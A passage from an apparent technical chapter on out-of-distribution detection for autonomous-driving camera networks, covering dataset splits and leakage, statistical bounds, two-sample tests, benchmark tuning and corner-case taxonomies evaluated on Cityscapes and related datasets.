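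Street images probably do not have these properties. A convex region containing the ordinary frames would also contain the average of any two, which is a double exposure rather than an ordinary frame. There could be a minimum distance between streets with and without a crate, but measured in pixels it could be no more than the 8,700 of the earlier example. The algorithm would then need a training image within that distance of nearly every ordinary frame, including slightly brighter ones, and a set of 2,975 images cannot provide this.

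Fog cannot satisfy the distance assumption. If a team calls a street OOD when visibility is below 200 metres, the limit separates frames at 199 and 201 metres that are almost identical. The third row of the table would still allow learning if frames became very rare near the limit, but there is no reason to expect that. However, these theorems apply only to algorithms that are given nothing but reference images. A team that has labelled foggy frames or an instrument that measures visibility can apply its limit directly.

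## Separating held-out test data from out-of-distribution data

Density and distance don't give a usable boundary around the Cityscapes training images, so people usually define the boundary with a list of files. Public datasets generally list training and test images separately, and people read too much into these lists in two opposite ways.

Some people treat a good score on the held-out test set as evidence that a network will cope with new conditions. Developers of systems that draw road maps from camera images did this for years, although most of their test images showed streets that were also in the training set. Others call everything outside the training set out-of-distribution (OOD). Tamang and colleagues' definition has this effect, and so does one based on the convex hull. If every new image is OOD, the label can't be used to determine when a car should hand over control.

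Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, describe a compromise that most papers on OOD detection make. The boundary of the in-distribution data is "fuzzy", and only the training images are unambiguously inside it. Researchers therefore declare the test split of the same dataset to be in-distribution, and either take OOD images from another source, such as a second dataset, or make them by altering the test images.

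This convention is easy to apply, but it makes "in-distribution" depend on how somebody split the files. Suppose a team sets a threshold so that a detector accepts 95% of held-out images. If those images are near copies of training frames, the detector will score them as unusually familiar, and the threshold will be too strict for ordinary streets elsewhere. The detector will then flag more than 5% of frames like image A, the dry street in a new city, even if the segmentation network handles them well.

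### Five ways to split driving video

A team with video from several cars, cities and seasons can hold out different parts of it, and each choice answers a different question.

| Held out | Shared with the training set | What the score estimates | Could A be a test image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random frames | Neighbouring frames, streets, weather, camera | Accuracy in between the training frames | No, because nearly every city ends up in both sets |
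| Whole recordings | Often the streets, usually the camera | Accuracy on another drive along familiar roads | Only if all recordings from its city are test recordings |
| Cities | Seasons, region, camera | Accuracy in new cities of a similar kind | Yes, it is a typical test image |
| Seasons | Cities, camera | Accuracy when the light and vegetation change | Only if the team also holds out its city |
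| Cameras | Cities and seasons, if both cameras drove the same routes | Accuracy with a different sensor and image processing | Only if the team also holds out its city |

The Cityscapes test set comes from cities that are absent from the training set, so the test score measures performance on images like A. It doesn't show how the network would handle an unfamiliar season or camera, because the team balanced the sets by time of year and used one camera system throughout.

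Even mild seasonal differences affect a network's score. To check their guess about soft autumn light, Cordts and colleagues also grouped the test images by outside temperature. Their network scored 4.5 percentage points higher on images from cold days and 0.9 points lower on images from warm days. Training specifically for cold or warm days raised the score on matching test images but not on the balanced test set.

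A split can also change two things at once. If a manufacturer's new camera has recorded only in Hamburg and its old one only in Munich, a lower score on the Hamburg images could be due to the camera or the city.

### How neighbouring frames leak

Leakage means that training gives a model information about the test data that it would not have in real use. Splitting video frames at random almost always causes leakage. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves about 80 cm between frames at Cityscapes' 17 frames per second. If a team randomly assigns 70% of the frames to training, 91% of the test frames have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set.

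Teams in industry make this mistake. In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), an interview study, one practitioner recalled pooling images from different vehicles and splitting them randomly, 70% for training and 30% for validation. Another case was harder to spot because cars had recorded the same place while driving in different directions, so the pixels differed. Interviewees in the design and verification groups said they had never come across leakage in their daily work. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) describes the same problem in drone footage, where random splits put near-duplicate views of one street in both the training and validation sets.

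Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, measured the effect by leaking images on purpose. They used 6,285 images from seven drives in Silicon Valley, five for training and two for testing. They copied some of the 1,790 test images into the training set, removed the same number of other training images, and retrained an object detector. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which is high when a detector finds most objects with few false alarms.

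The mAP was 0.486 with no leakage, 0.595 with 10% of the test images leaked, and 0.835 with all of them leaked. If leaking 10% had improved results only on the leaked images, and had brought them to the level of the fully leaked test, the mAP should have risen by about 0.1 × (0.835 − 0.486) = 0.035, but it rose by 0.109. This check is rough because the mAP is not a simple average over images, but it suggests that most of the gain came from unleaked test images from the same drives as the leaked ones.

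Keeping the frames in time order helps only a little. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compares three splits for a different task, separating the colours of surfaces from the light that falls on them. The score, in decibels (higher is better), was 17.65 with random frames, 17.28 when the test frames came later in the same scenes, and 16.16 with entirely new scenes. The random split therefore made the squared error look about 30% smaller than it was on new scenes.

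### Different drives, same streets

Holding out whole recordings keeps neighbouring frames from being split between the training and test sets, but both sets may still include the same street, recorded on different days. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) shows how much this matters for online mapping, in which a network draws the lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings around a car from what its sensors currently detect. Most researchers trained and tested such networks on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recordings from Boston and Singapore, or on Argoverse 2, which covers six American cities. Both datasets assign whole recordings to the training or test set, but about 86% of the test samples in nuScenes and about 42% in Argoverse 2 lie within 5 metres of a training sample.

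The study retrained existing networks on two new kinds of split. One puts different neighbourhoods of the same cities in each set, and the other puts different cities in each set. The table gives the mAP (from 0 to 100) of MapTRv2, a leading camera-based network. The figures for new cities are averages over several splits.

| Test locations | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original split, many of the same streets | 72.7 | 65.3 |
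| New areas of the same cities | 26.2 | 55.2 |
| New cities | 21.4 | 45.5 |

On nuScenes, the score fell by 46.5 points when the test moved to new streets, and by only about five more when it moved on to new cities. Most of the original score therefore depended on having seen the streets before. Two other results support this. A related network trained on the original split correctly drew a road edge that was hidden from every camera. When the researchers trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 in new areas.

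The ranking of the networks stayed largely the same, so the original split was still somewhat useful for comparing them. It was less reliable for design decisions. Training the network to estimate depth as an extra task had appeared to help on nuScenes, but the benefit was no longer significant in new areas.

A random split of the Cityscapes video would reward a segmentation network for remembering buildings and traffic signs, which don't move. Eleven of the 19 Cityscapes classes describe the surroundings. The network would probably still gain less from familiar streets than a lane-detection network would, since cars and people move while lane markings stay in place.

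The actual Cityscapes split seems sound. In one control experiment, Cordts and colleagues used a very coarse version of an image's correct labels to find the training image with the most similar coarse labels, then used that training image's full labels as the prediction. This gave a mean IoU of only 21%. Copying the layout of the most similar training street therefore works poorly, even when the correct labels help identify that street.

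### What 1,525 images without a failure can show

Suppose we define a failure as an image in which the network misses a person completely, and it has no failures on the 1,525 Cityscapes test images. If the images are independent and the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)^1525

This equals 5% when p is about 0.2%. A network with a higher failure rate would have had more than a 95% chance of failing at least once, so we have 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.2%. For n images without a failure, the bound is approximately 3/n.

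The bound applies only to images drawn in the same way as the test images. If 5% of the images a car's camera takes are foggy and the network fails on one in five of them, fog alone adds one percentage point to its failure rate, five times the bound. Testing on clear images, however many, would not reveal these failures.

Correlated frames make the calculation misleading even for clear streets. Each labelled Cityscapes image comes from a snippet of 30 frames. If the team had labelled every frame, the test set would have 45,750 images, and the formula would give a bound of about 0.007%. But if the network nearly always succeeds or fails on a whole snippet, there are still 1,525 independent trials, and the bound remains about 0.2%.

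Failures may also depend on something a whole city shares, such as its style of street furniture. The relevant sample size is then the number of cities. The finely labelled images in all three Cityscapes sets come from only 27 cities. Even if all 27 were randomly chosen test cities and the network worked well in every one, it could still fail in up to about 10% of similar cities.

### Teaching a network to tell two datasets apart

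Researchers can test directly whether two sets of images come from different distributions by using a classifier two-sample test. They label each image with the set it came from, train a network on some of the images to predict that label, and measure its accuracy on the rest. The null hypothesis in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) is that the two distributions are equal. If they are, and the sets are the same size, the network should be right about half the time. An accuracy clearly above 50% is evidence that the distributions differ.

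An accuracy of 50% means only that this network found no difference with this many images. In the earlier example, the two cities' frames have average brightnesses of 100 and 95, both with a standard deviation of 20. If brightness is normally distributed, the best rule based on it assigns frames below 97.5 to the darker city and is right only 55% of the time. With 400 held-out frames, accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.5 / √400, or 2.5 percentage points, if the cities did not differ. This real shift would therefore typically give a result only two standard deviations above chance.

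*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that the test is unsuitable for small datasets, because the images that train the classifier can't also count towards the result. With driving video, if neighbouring frames fall on both sides of the test's own split, the classifier may reach a high accuracy by recognising individual drives, even when the two sets contain the same kinds of drives in the same conditions. A team should therefore hold out whole drives here too.

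Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, applied the idea to collections that ought to be hard to tell apart. They trained a network on a million images from each of three large, varied web datasets (YFCC, CC and DataComp) to identify which dataset an image came from. The network was right for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4%, although they could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked.

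The result holds across different choices of datasets. Liu and He tried all 20 combinations of three datasets out of six, and accuracy was above 62% in all of them and above 80% in 16. The result also doesn't depend much on compression artefacts or other fine detail, since accuracy was still 68.4% when the images were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. As a control, they drew three sets at random from a single dataset, and the network did no better than chance on new images from these sets.

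A follow-up study, *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), traces some of the differences to how people collected the images. YFCC comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr and has many outdoor scenes and people. DataComp's creators selected images that resembled those in ImageNet, which may be why its images contain fewer kinds of object.

Liu and He deliberately left out datasets limited to one kind of scene, and named Cityscapes as an example. Street datasets have their own cities, cameras and mounting positions, so they should be at least as easy to recognise as the datasets Liu and He included. Strictly speaking, then, nearly every new dataset is OOD relative to every other, even if the difference is as harmless as whether the car's bonnet is visible at the bottom of the frame.

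The control experiment also illustrates why no split of an ordinary driving dataset fully satisfies both halves of the i.i.d. assumption. A random split of frames gives two sets that have the same distribution but are far from independent, while a split by city makes them much less dependent but their distributions slightly different. For a safety claim, the split by city is usually better, because its score is more likely to be too low than too high for a car that will drive in both familiar and unfamiliar cities.

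### A near-identical test set that lowered accuracy

Small differences in how images are collected can greatly affect accuracy. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid annotators the same instructions. Existing classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the 10,000 new images, with the best one falling from 83% to 72%.

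To find the cause, they split the change in error into three parts. Let S and S′ be the old and new test sets, D and D′ the distributions they come from, and L a classifier's error rate. Then

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The last bracket is the sampling error in the new test set. With 10,000 images, chance alone would rarely move the measured accuracy by more than one percentage point. The first bracket, the adaptivity gap, is the effect of years of tuning classifiers on the old test set. It was probably not the main cause, because newer classifiers lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, even though their developers had more chances to learn the test set's peculiarities. The ranking also hardly changed. This leaves the middle bracket, a difference between the distributions, as the likely main cause. Recht and colleagues could restore almost all of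 the original accuracy by choosing only the easiest of their candidate images.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) later gave a more specific explanation. Recht and colleagues had matched the two test sets by selection frequency, the share of annotators who agree that an image shows its class. A few annotators give only a noisy estimate of an image's true selection frequency, and matching these estimates introduces a bias.

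Suppose 90% of annotators would select a clear image and 60% would select a vague one. The old pool of candidates has equal numbers of both, and the new pool has three vague images for each clear one. A team shows every image to ten annotators and keeps those that exactly eight select. About 62% of the images kept from the old pool are clear, compared with only about 35% from the new pool. The two sets have the same measured selection frequency, but the new one is harder. After the 2020 study's correction for this bias, about 3.6 of the original 11.7 points remained unexplained.

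The replication is better evidence of how hard it is to collect the same distribution twice than of classifiers overfitting to ImageNet, though it is sometimes cited as proof of overfitting. Similarly, if a team recorded street images in A's city and accuracy fell by three points, the cause could be the city, or the team could have chosen frames with busier crossings than Cordts and colleagues did.

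### Tuning on OOD test images

Repeated use of an ordinary test set did little visible harm in the ImageNet study. The danger is greater when the test set is OOD, because the settings that suit it may be very different from those that suit the training data. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) examines a case from visual question answering, where a model answers written questions about images. The VQA-CP benchmark re-splits an older dataset so that common answers to a type of question in the training set are rare in the test set. For example, the correct answer to one type of question might usually be "yes" in the training set but "no" in the test set.

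The benchmark had no validation set, so almost all developers chose their models' settings on the OOD test set. Many methods also benefited from the reversal of the answers, whether or not their designers meant them to. To show how easy this is, the study tested a program that ignores the image and picks answers at random, favouring those that were rare in training. It answered 83% of the yes/no questions correctly, compared with 73% for the best earlier method in the comparison. On held-out questions from the training distribution, it scored only 55%. The study calls this an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people target it.

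A driving team could easily do something similar. If its only OOD test images show artificial fog, it may find that flagging every low-contrast frame gives an excellent AUROC. The team still wouldn't know whether this method detects crates, and it might learn little about how well the method detects real fog.

Withholding the test labels, as Cityscapes does, makes tuning harder but doesn't prevent it. Abrecht and colleagues note that information leaks whenever developers evaluate one model after another on the same hidden set. The study of VQA-CP recommends testing the same trained model on both in-distribution and OOD data, which would have exposed the random program. It also suggests that future benchmarks include several kinds and degrees of shift.

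Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, propose a stricter remedy for OOD detectors, which uses three datasets instead of two:

1. The first dataset supplies the in-distribution images.
2. The second supplies OOD images for choosing the detector's threshold and other settings.
3. The third supplies different OOD images, which the developers use only for the final test.

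They rotated the datasets through these roles, which gave 308 combinations for each method. An ordinary classifier trained to separate the first two datasets was almost perfect on new images from both. When the OOD images came from a third dataset, its average accuracy fell to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best detector they tested stayed below 80% on the more realistic images.

Some later evaluations use only part of this remedy. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, requires that OOD images used in training share no categories with the OOD test images. This prevents a detector from learning the test categories, but the training and test images could still share quirks of how they were collected. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) examines detectors that developers tune on one part of an OOD dataset and test on another. Such a test rules out memorising individual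 images, but a detector that has only learned to recognise the dataset will pass it. When the study held out whole OOD datasets instead, most of the reported improvement disappeared. Splitting video by frame is a similar mistake, because it also holds out single images instead of their source.

For the Cityscapes network, the three-dataset protocol could mean choosing the threshold on foggy frames and testing it on frames with lost cargo. This test is fair for a detector meant to catch anything unusual, but too harsh for one that only has to catch fog. For a fog detector, the team could tune on artificial fog and test on real fog from another source, as long as it claims only that the detector recognises fog.

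### Labelling a split

A team can settle most of these questions before computing any scores:

1. **State the reference distribution and the sense of OOD.** For example, the reference could be dry daytime streets in central Europe, and the sense could be covariate shift.
2. **List what the two sets share.** Check for common recordings, streets, cities, seasons and cameras. If neighbouring frames appear in both sets, split the data again.
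3. **Compare the differences with the reference.** If the test images differ only in ways that the reference allows, call them held-out and in-distribution by convention, and say which unit was held out. If they differ in a way that it excludes, call them OOD and name the difference.
4. **Check who has used the test set.** If anyone has chosen a threshold, model or training setting with it, call it a validation set, whether or not it is OOD.
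5. **Count independent units.** Report the number of drives and cities along with the number of images.

A two-sample test can help with the second step by revealing an unlisted difference, such as a change in image compression. It should not be the basis for the third step, because it would label almost every new dataset OOD.

The Cityscapes validation set is held-out data from different cities than the training set. Under the reference from the first step, it is in-distribution by convention. If the reference were the training cities alone, the network's score on the validation set would be a small test of generalisation.

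## Classifying unusual road images

A team that calls a set of images OOD also has to say how those images differ from the reference. Engineers who work on driving cameras often do this with lists of "corner cases", which are rare or difficult road situations. The tree in the road (F) and the child behind the car (H) fit in these lists, although Yang and colleagues' general framework leaves them out.

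### Unpredictable, relevant and in the way

Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, wanted a program that could warn a car of unusual situations or search recorded video for frames worth training on. They found no accepted definition of a corner case, so they proposed one with three conditions: an object of a relevant class must be present, it must be in a relevant location, and a modern driving system must be unable to predict it. An aircraft that suddenly enters the top of the picture may be unpredictable, but it is usually irrelevant to driving. A pedestrian who behaves erratically far from the car's path is not in a relevant location. Strange events that the system can predict don't count either, because the car will handle them normally.

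A network predicts the next video frame from the last few, and the program measures predictability by comparing the prediction with the frame the camera records. A second network segments the frame to identify what it shows and where. Bolte and colleagues treat only the eight Cityscapes classes of people and vehicles as relevant.

The segmentation matters because one pedestrian has little effect on the error over a whole frame. If a child covers 40 by 100 pixels of a Cityscapes-sized frame and the prediction is off by 100 brightness levels there, the mean squared error rises by about 19. Being off by 5 levels everywhere adds 25, and the car's motion alone could easily cause that.

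Of images B to H, only H clearly fits this definition, and only if the child is stepping into the car's path. The fog in B and C is not an object, although a car that suddenly emerges from it could qualify. The Indian street in D and the dead part of the sensor in G contain no particular object that would count. The tree in F is in a relevant location, but vegetation is not a relevant class. The crate in E counts only if the network misclassifies it as a person or vehicle. Bolte and colleagues knew that segmentation networks assign unknown objects to known classes, and they left this problem to a future detector that would examine single frames.

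### Five levels of corner case

Two of Bolte's co-authors helped publish a broader classification in 2020, and *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) added a long list of examples. The classification has five levels, ordered by how hard its authors expect detection to be.

| Level | Types | Examples from the list | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
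| Pixel | Local outlier, global outlier | Dead pixels or a leaf on the windscreen; glare at the end of a tunnel | G |
| Domain | Domain shift | Heavy snow; driving on the left after leaving the Channel Tunnel | B, C, D |
| Object | Single-point anomaly, or novelty | A bear in a residential street; a person with a walking frame | E |
| Scene | Contextual anomaly, collective anomaly | A tree that fell on the street in a storm; a demonstration | F |
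| Scenario | Risky, novel or anomalous scenario | Overtaking a cyclist; a first railway crossing, with open gates; a person stepping out from behind a parked trailer | H |

Breitenstein and colleagues use "outlier" only for pixel values, "anomaly" for objects and scenes, and "novelty" for objects of unknown classes. Under these definitions, the dead sensor in G is an outlier and the child in H belongs to an anomalous scenario. The definitions in Ruff and colleagues' cat example reverse the two terms, so G is an anomaly and H is an outlier.

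The three types of scenario differ in whether the training data contain similar scenes and whether a collision is likely. A risky scenario is familiar but dangerous, a novel one is unfamiliar but harmless, and an anomalous one is both unfamiliar and dangerous. Image H therefore shows an anomalous scenario if the training data contain no children stepping out from behind cars, and a risky one if they do.

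Some of the other boundaries are vague. A local outlier affects one or a few pixels and a global one affects many or all of them, but a white block that covers 1% of a Cityscapes image contains about 21,000 pixels. Breitenstein and colleagues seem to use "local" for small areas, so G probably qualifies. Image D is harder to place because one photograph can belong to two levels at once. A domain shift is supposed to change the appearance of a scene without changing its meaning, but traffic in India keeps to the left, and some of the vehicles may fit none of the 19 classes.

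Breitenstein and colleagues say they follow Bolte's definition, but much of their list does not meet it. For example, glare is not an object, and a railway crossing with open gates poses no danger. Within two years, the term had broadened from a specific kind of surprise to almost anything unusual on the road.

The levels are more useful for choosing a detection method. Breitenstein and colleagues think training an object-level detector on examples of strange objects defeats its purpose, because the detector would then find only similar objects. Training on examples does make sense for G, because developers can simulate dead pixels. Video would also help, since a dead block stays in the same place in the picture while the street moves.

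### Other sensors and other names

In 2021, Florian Heidecker and colleagues grouped the levels into layers to suit radar and lidar as well; lidar measures distances with laser light. According to *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022), their sensor layer includes dead pixels, dirty lenses, faulty lasers and radar interference. The content layer contains the domain, object and scene levels, and the temporal layer contains the scenarios.

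The new sensor layer sorts faults by cause instead of size. Its hardware level covers dead pixels and broken lenses, and its physical level covers dirt and overexposure. We can therefore place G if we know the cause, but a single image may not show it, because a block of dead pixels could look exactly like a white sticker on the lens.

Heidecker and colleagues also added a method layer for problems that arise in the model. Bogdoll's *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2025) combines all these layers and divides them into internal and external anomalies. An internal anomaly originates in the driving system and leads to wrong outputs. An external anomaly is something in the surroundings whose representation is unlikely under the training data distribution. For example, the anomaly is internal if a model cannot tell whether an ordinary pedestrian is moving, but both internal and external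 if it misses a pedestrian in a costume that was absent from the training data.

Bogdoll had to change one of the older types to fit the external definition. A risky scenario originally had to be familiar from training, so it could hardly have a low likelihood under the training data. He dropped the familiarity requirement.

"Edge case" is another common term, which some authors use interchangeably with "corner case" and others distinguish from it. Bogdoll cites a joint specification by SAE and the German standards institute DIN that defines a corner case as a rare combination of conditions that a system could handle separately, and an edge case as a condition that is challenging because of its extreme value or its mere presence. By these definitions, the dense fog in C is an edge case. A crate in light fog could be a corner case if the system can handle crates and light fog separately but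 not together. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) uses "edge case" more broadly, for unusual conditions, sensor limitations and unexpected objects. It notes that researchers often count methods for finding edge cases as OOD detection.

Researchers also disagree about levels when they use the same classification. In *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner (2022) sorted 25 methods for camera images into 13 for the object level, nine for the scene level and three for domain shifts. Of the 11 methods that had been tested on versions of Lost and Found, a set of street images with obstacles on the road, they put six under the object level and five under the scene level. A crate like the one in E can be classed as an unknown object or as a known object in the wrong place, depending on the method used to detect it.

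People still use the levels despite these disagreements. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark for the part of a driving system that plans the car's path, describes corner cases as a range from sensor problems to dangerous interactions. It tests planners on pairs of real scenes.

### Why a traffic jam is on the list

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that lists of examples are based on what people find difficult rather than on a model's training data. Their best example is the traffic jam, which Breitenstein and colleagues list as a collective anomaly. According to Schmidt and colleagues, BMW and Daimler already sell systems that drive by themselves only in traffic jams, so jams are normal for those systems.

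The objection is right about the list but applies less to the definitions behind it. Breitenstein and colleagues define a collective anomaly as known objects in an *unseen* quantity, which already refers to the training data. The 2022 survey also describes a later method from Breitenstein's group that learns the usual number of objects of each class from a reference dataset and checks whether a scene has more or fewer. Forty vehicles in one image would be far above the Cityscapes average of about twelve, but if the reference dataset were recordings of motorway jams, an empty road could be the anomaly. Copying "traffic jam" from the list without checking it against the training data is therefore a mistake.

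A team can also use a list of examples to decide what to record before it has any data, an advantage that Schmidt and colleagues underrate. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes machine-readable descriptions for this purpose. Its description of a glare scene gives the level and type of the corner case, the season, the height of the sun, and the position and movement of a pedestrian. Engineers could use such descriptions to search existing recordings or build simulations. A team cannot work out which unfamiliar situations to film from a definition based only on the training data.

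### Semantic and covariate corner cases

Schmidt and colleagues replace the levels with two types, which they define by probabilities. Let P(x, y) be the distribution of the images and labels seen in training, with P_X for images alone and P_Y for labels alone. A new image x with label y is a corner case if

P(x, y) ≈ 0

It is a semantic corner case if something new appears in part of an otherwise familiar image:

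P_Y(y) ≈ 0, P_X(x_part) ≈ 0 and P_X(x) > 0

It is a covariate corner case if the image as a whole is unfamiliar but its labels are not:

P_X(x) ≈ 0 and P_Y(y) > 0

Schmidt and colleagues call an image a combined corner case if both the image and its labels are unfamiliar, as with a crate in dense fog. A type of image stops being a corner case once developers add it to the training data. For example, foggy streets are corner cases for the Cityscapes network but not for a network trained on many images of them.

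The conditions on y in the formulas only make sense for individual classes, such as "car" or "crate". For a segmentation network, y is a map of about two million class labels, and neither the exact map for image A nor the one for image E will occur in the training set.

The conditions for a semantic corner case also conflict with each other. An image cannot be more probable than one of its parts. If a particular patch showing a crate appears in one frame in a million, frames that contain this patch and match x everywhere else are at most that common. So if P_X(x_part) is zero, P_X(x) must be zero too. The definition can still work if P_X(x) measures only the general appearance of the image and ignores small details.

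Schmidt and colleagues assign the pixel and domain levels to covariate corner cases and the object level to semantic ones. Their text treats the scene level as semantic, but their table gives it a full tick under covariate and only a bracketed tick under semantic. They add that a known object in an odd place is not a corner case for a model that does not use location. Whether F is a corner case therefore depends on the model, even though the formulas include only the data.

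The table compares the three approaches, with Cityscapes as the reference.

| Image | Bolte and colleagues | Bogdoll | Schmidt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, light fog | No | External, domain level | Covariate, if unfamiliar enough |
| C, dense fog | Only if something emerges from the fog | External, domain level | Covariate |
| D, street in India | No | External, domain level | Covariate, and semantic where it shows new objects |
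| E, crate | Only if mistaken for a person or vehicle | External, object level | Semantic |
| F, tree in the road | No | External, scene level | Depends on the model |
| G, dead part of the sensor | No | Internal, hardware level | Covariate |
| H, child behind a car | Yes, if in the car's path | External, scenario level | Neither type |

### Where the probabilities come from

In these definitions, P is the empirical distribution of the training set. It gives every new image a probability of zero, so all eight images would be corner cases. The detector avoids this by smoothing the training images into a density instead of using P, and the smoothing determines which new images count as familiar.

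Schmidt and colleagues trained a segmentation network called U3HS on Cityscapes. Its encoder, the first half of the network, converts an image into a grid of features. They average each feature over the grid to get one list of numbers, z, per image. They then use one of two scores. The first is the density at z of a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several normal distributions, fitted to the lists from the training images. The second is the squared distance from z to the 50th nearest of those lists, with a minus sign so that a higher score means a more familiar image.

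Averaging over the grid makes small objects hard to detect. A crate that covers 100 by 100 pixels fills 0.5% of a Cityscapes image and probably has little effect on the average. Moving a tree from the roadside to the middle of the road might change the average even less. The method can therefore be sensitive to fog but almost insensitive to E and F.

For new objects, Schmidt and colleagues use a separate score for each pixel. The network outputs a positive number κ for each of K classes, and the uncertainty is K divided by their sum. With 19 classes, a sum of 19 gives an uncertainty of 1, and a sum of 190 gives 0.1. Pixels with high uncertainty may belong to an unknown object. As evidence, the paper shows pictures from earlier work in which this method and a newer network, Prior2Former, detect a bear and a frisbee.

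Because of the smoothing, adding a few examples of a corner case to the training set may not stop it from counting as one. Suppose a team adds 20 foggy frames. The empirical distribution now includes fog, but the 50th nearest neighbour of a new foggy frame is still a clear street, so the frame may still look unusual. With 500 foggy frames, it probably would not. In practice, the number 50 is part of the definition, although the formulas don't include it.

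### Weather or a different camera

Schmidt and colleagues tested the whole-image scores on five sets of street images, with Cityscapes as the in-distribution data. The table also includes a simpler score, the U3HS uncertainty averaged over all pixels.

| Test images | Intended difference from Cityscapes | AUROC, Gaussian mixture | AUROC, average uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Real fog, rain, snow and night | 99.9% | 29.5% |
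| A2D2 | Minor domain shift | 99.9% | 37.0% |
| Indian Driving Dataset | Major domain shift | 99.8% | 9.5% |
| Rainy Cityscapes | Artificial rain | 99.1% | 44.6% |
| Foggy Cityscapes | Artificial fog | 84.5% | 50.2% |

The nearest-neighbour score was within one percentage point of the Gaussian mixture on every dataset. The average uncertainty did about as well as chance or worse. Schmidt and colleagues think averaging hides important patterns in the uncertainty, but that alone should give results near 50%. An AUROC of 9.5% means the network was usually *more* certain about Indian streets than about Cityscapes.

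ACDC, A2D2 and the Indian images differ from Cityscapes in camera and collection process as well as in weather or location, so the scores above 99% may partly reflect how the images were collected. Liu and He showed that a network can easily recognise which dataset a photograph comes from. The A2D2 result makes this explanation more likely. Schmidt and colleagues chose A2D2, which the carmaker Audi recorded, to represent a minor shift, yet the detector separated it from Cityscapes as well as it separated streets in India or in snow. When they plotted the features of 100 images from each dataset, only Foggy Cityscapes overlapped with Cityscapes.

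The two artificial sets are better tests of weather because they alter Cityscapes images and keep the original camera, but their results are mixed. The detector scores 99.1% on rain, so it can detect a change without a new camera, although artificial rain may leave traces that real rain would not. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the rain score is slightly lower than the others because of different cameras. The AUROC for fog is 15 points lower than for ACDC.

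A fairer test would add clear daytime images from the camera that recorded ACDC. If the detector flagged those as readily as the snowy ones, snow would explain little of its 99.9%. Until somebody runs such a test, the result is good evidence that the detector can separate datasets but only weak evidence that it recognises bad weather.

### Three thicknesses of fog

The 84.5% for fog is an average over three thicknesses. Schmidt and colleagues also report the result for each thickness, together with the accuracy of the two segmentation networks. The visibility at each thickness follows from the fog formula given earlier.

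| Fog setting β | Visibility | AUROC | FPR@95 | Mean IoU, Prior2Former | Mean IoU, U3HS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 67.8% | 84.3% | 75.8% | 58.8% |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 87.2% | 44.8% | 73.6% | 56.2% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 98.5% | 7.0% | 68.5% | 51.9% |

Image B has the lightest of these fogs, so the detector would often miss it. Image C, with a visibility of 50 metres, is foggier than anything in the test and would presumably be easy to detect.

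The FPR@95 for all three fogs together was 64%. If in-distribution images were the positive class, it should have been close to 45%, the average of the three separate values. The paper therefore seems to treat OOD images as positive. If so, a detector that catches 95% of frames like B also flags 84% of clear frames.

Schmidt and colleagues argue that failing to detect light fog matters less because light fog does little harm to segmentation. They report correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between the FPR@95 and the accuracy of the two networks. But each correlation rests on only three points, and any two quantities that change steadily as fog thickens will correlate strongly. With three points, a correlation must exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and theirs don't. The table therefore can't establish the claim, though it may well be true.

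They also say that poor detection of light fog is consistent with their definition, because a lightly foggy image does not have a probability near zero. This makes the definition hard to test. If a low score makes a foggy image a corner case and a high score means it is not one, the detector cannot miss anything. Someone has to decide by another method which foggy images the detector should flag.

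A second experiment suggests that even light fog can impair obstacle detection. Schmidt and colleagues added the same three fogs to Lost and Found, kept the labels and measured how well the two networks found the obstacles. The FPR@95 of U3HS rose from 26% on clear images to 45% in the lightest fog. Its average precision, which is high when a detector finds most obstacle pixels with few false alarms, fell from 55.8% to 51.7%. The whole-image detector could barely detect this fog, with an AUROC of 60.5%. It detected the thickest fog much better, with an AUROC of 88.2%, but the FPR@95 of U3HS was slightly lower there than in the lightest fog, at 41%.

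Prior2Former's average precision instead rose from 66.6% on clear images to 69.6% in the thickest fog, perhaps because the fog hid distant clutter while the obstacles stayed visible. A foggy street with a crate can therefore meet the definition of a combined corner case while worsening one network's performance and slightly improving another's.

Detection also depends on the size of a sensor fault. Schmidt and colleagues covered parts of Cityscapes images with white boxes much like the one in G. Larger boxes were easier to detect, with a rank correlation of over 0.99 between area and AUROC across 20 sizes, from 0.7% to 11.9% of the image. The researchers left out smaller boxes because the detector did not find them reliably. The smallest box tested, about 121 by 121 pixels, is large enough to hide the crate in the earlier example. Breitenstein and colleagues place pixel faults at the lowest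 level of difficulty, but a small one can be dangerous and hard to find.
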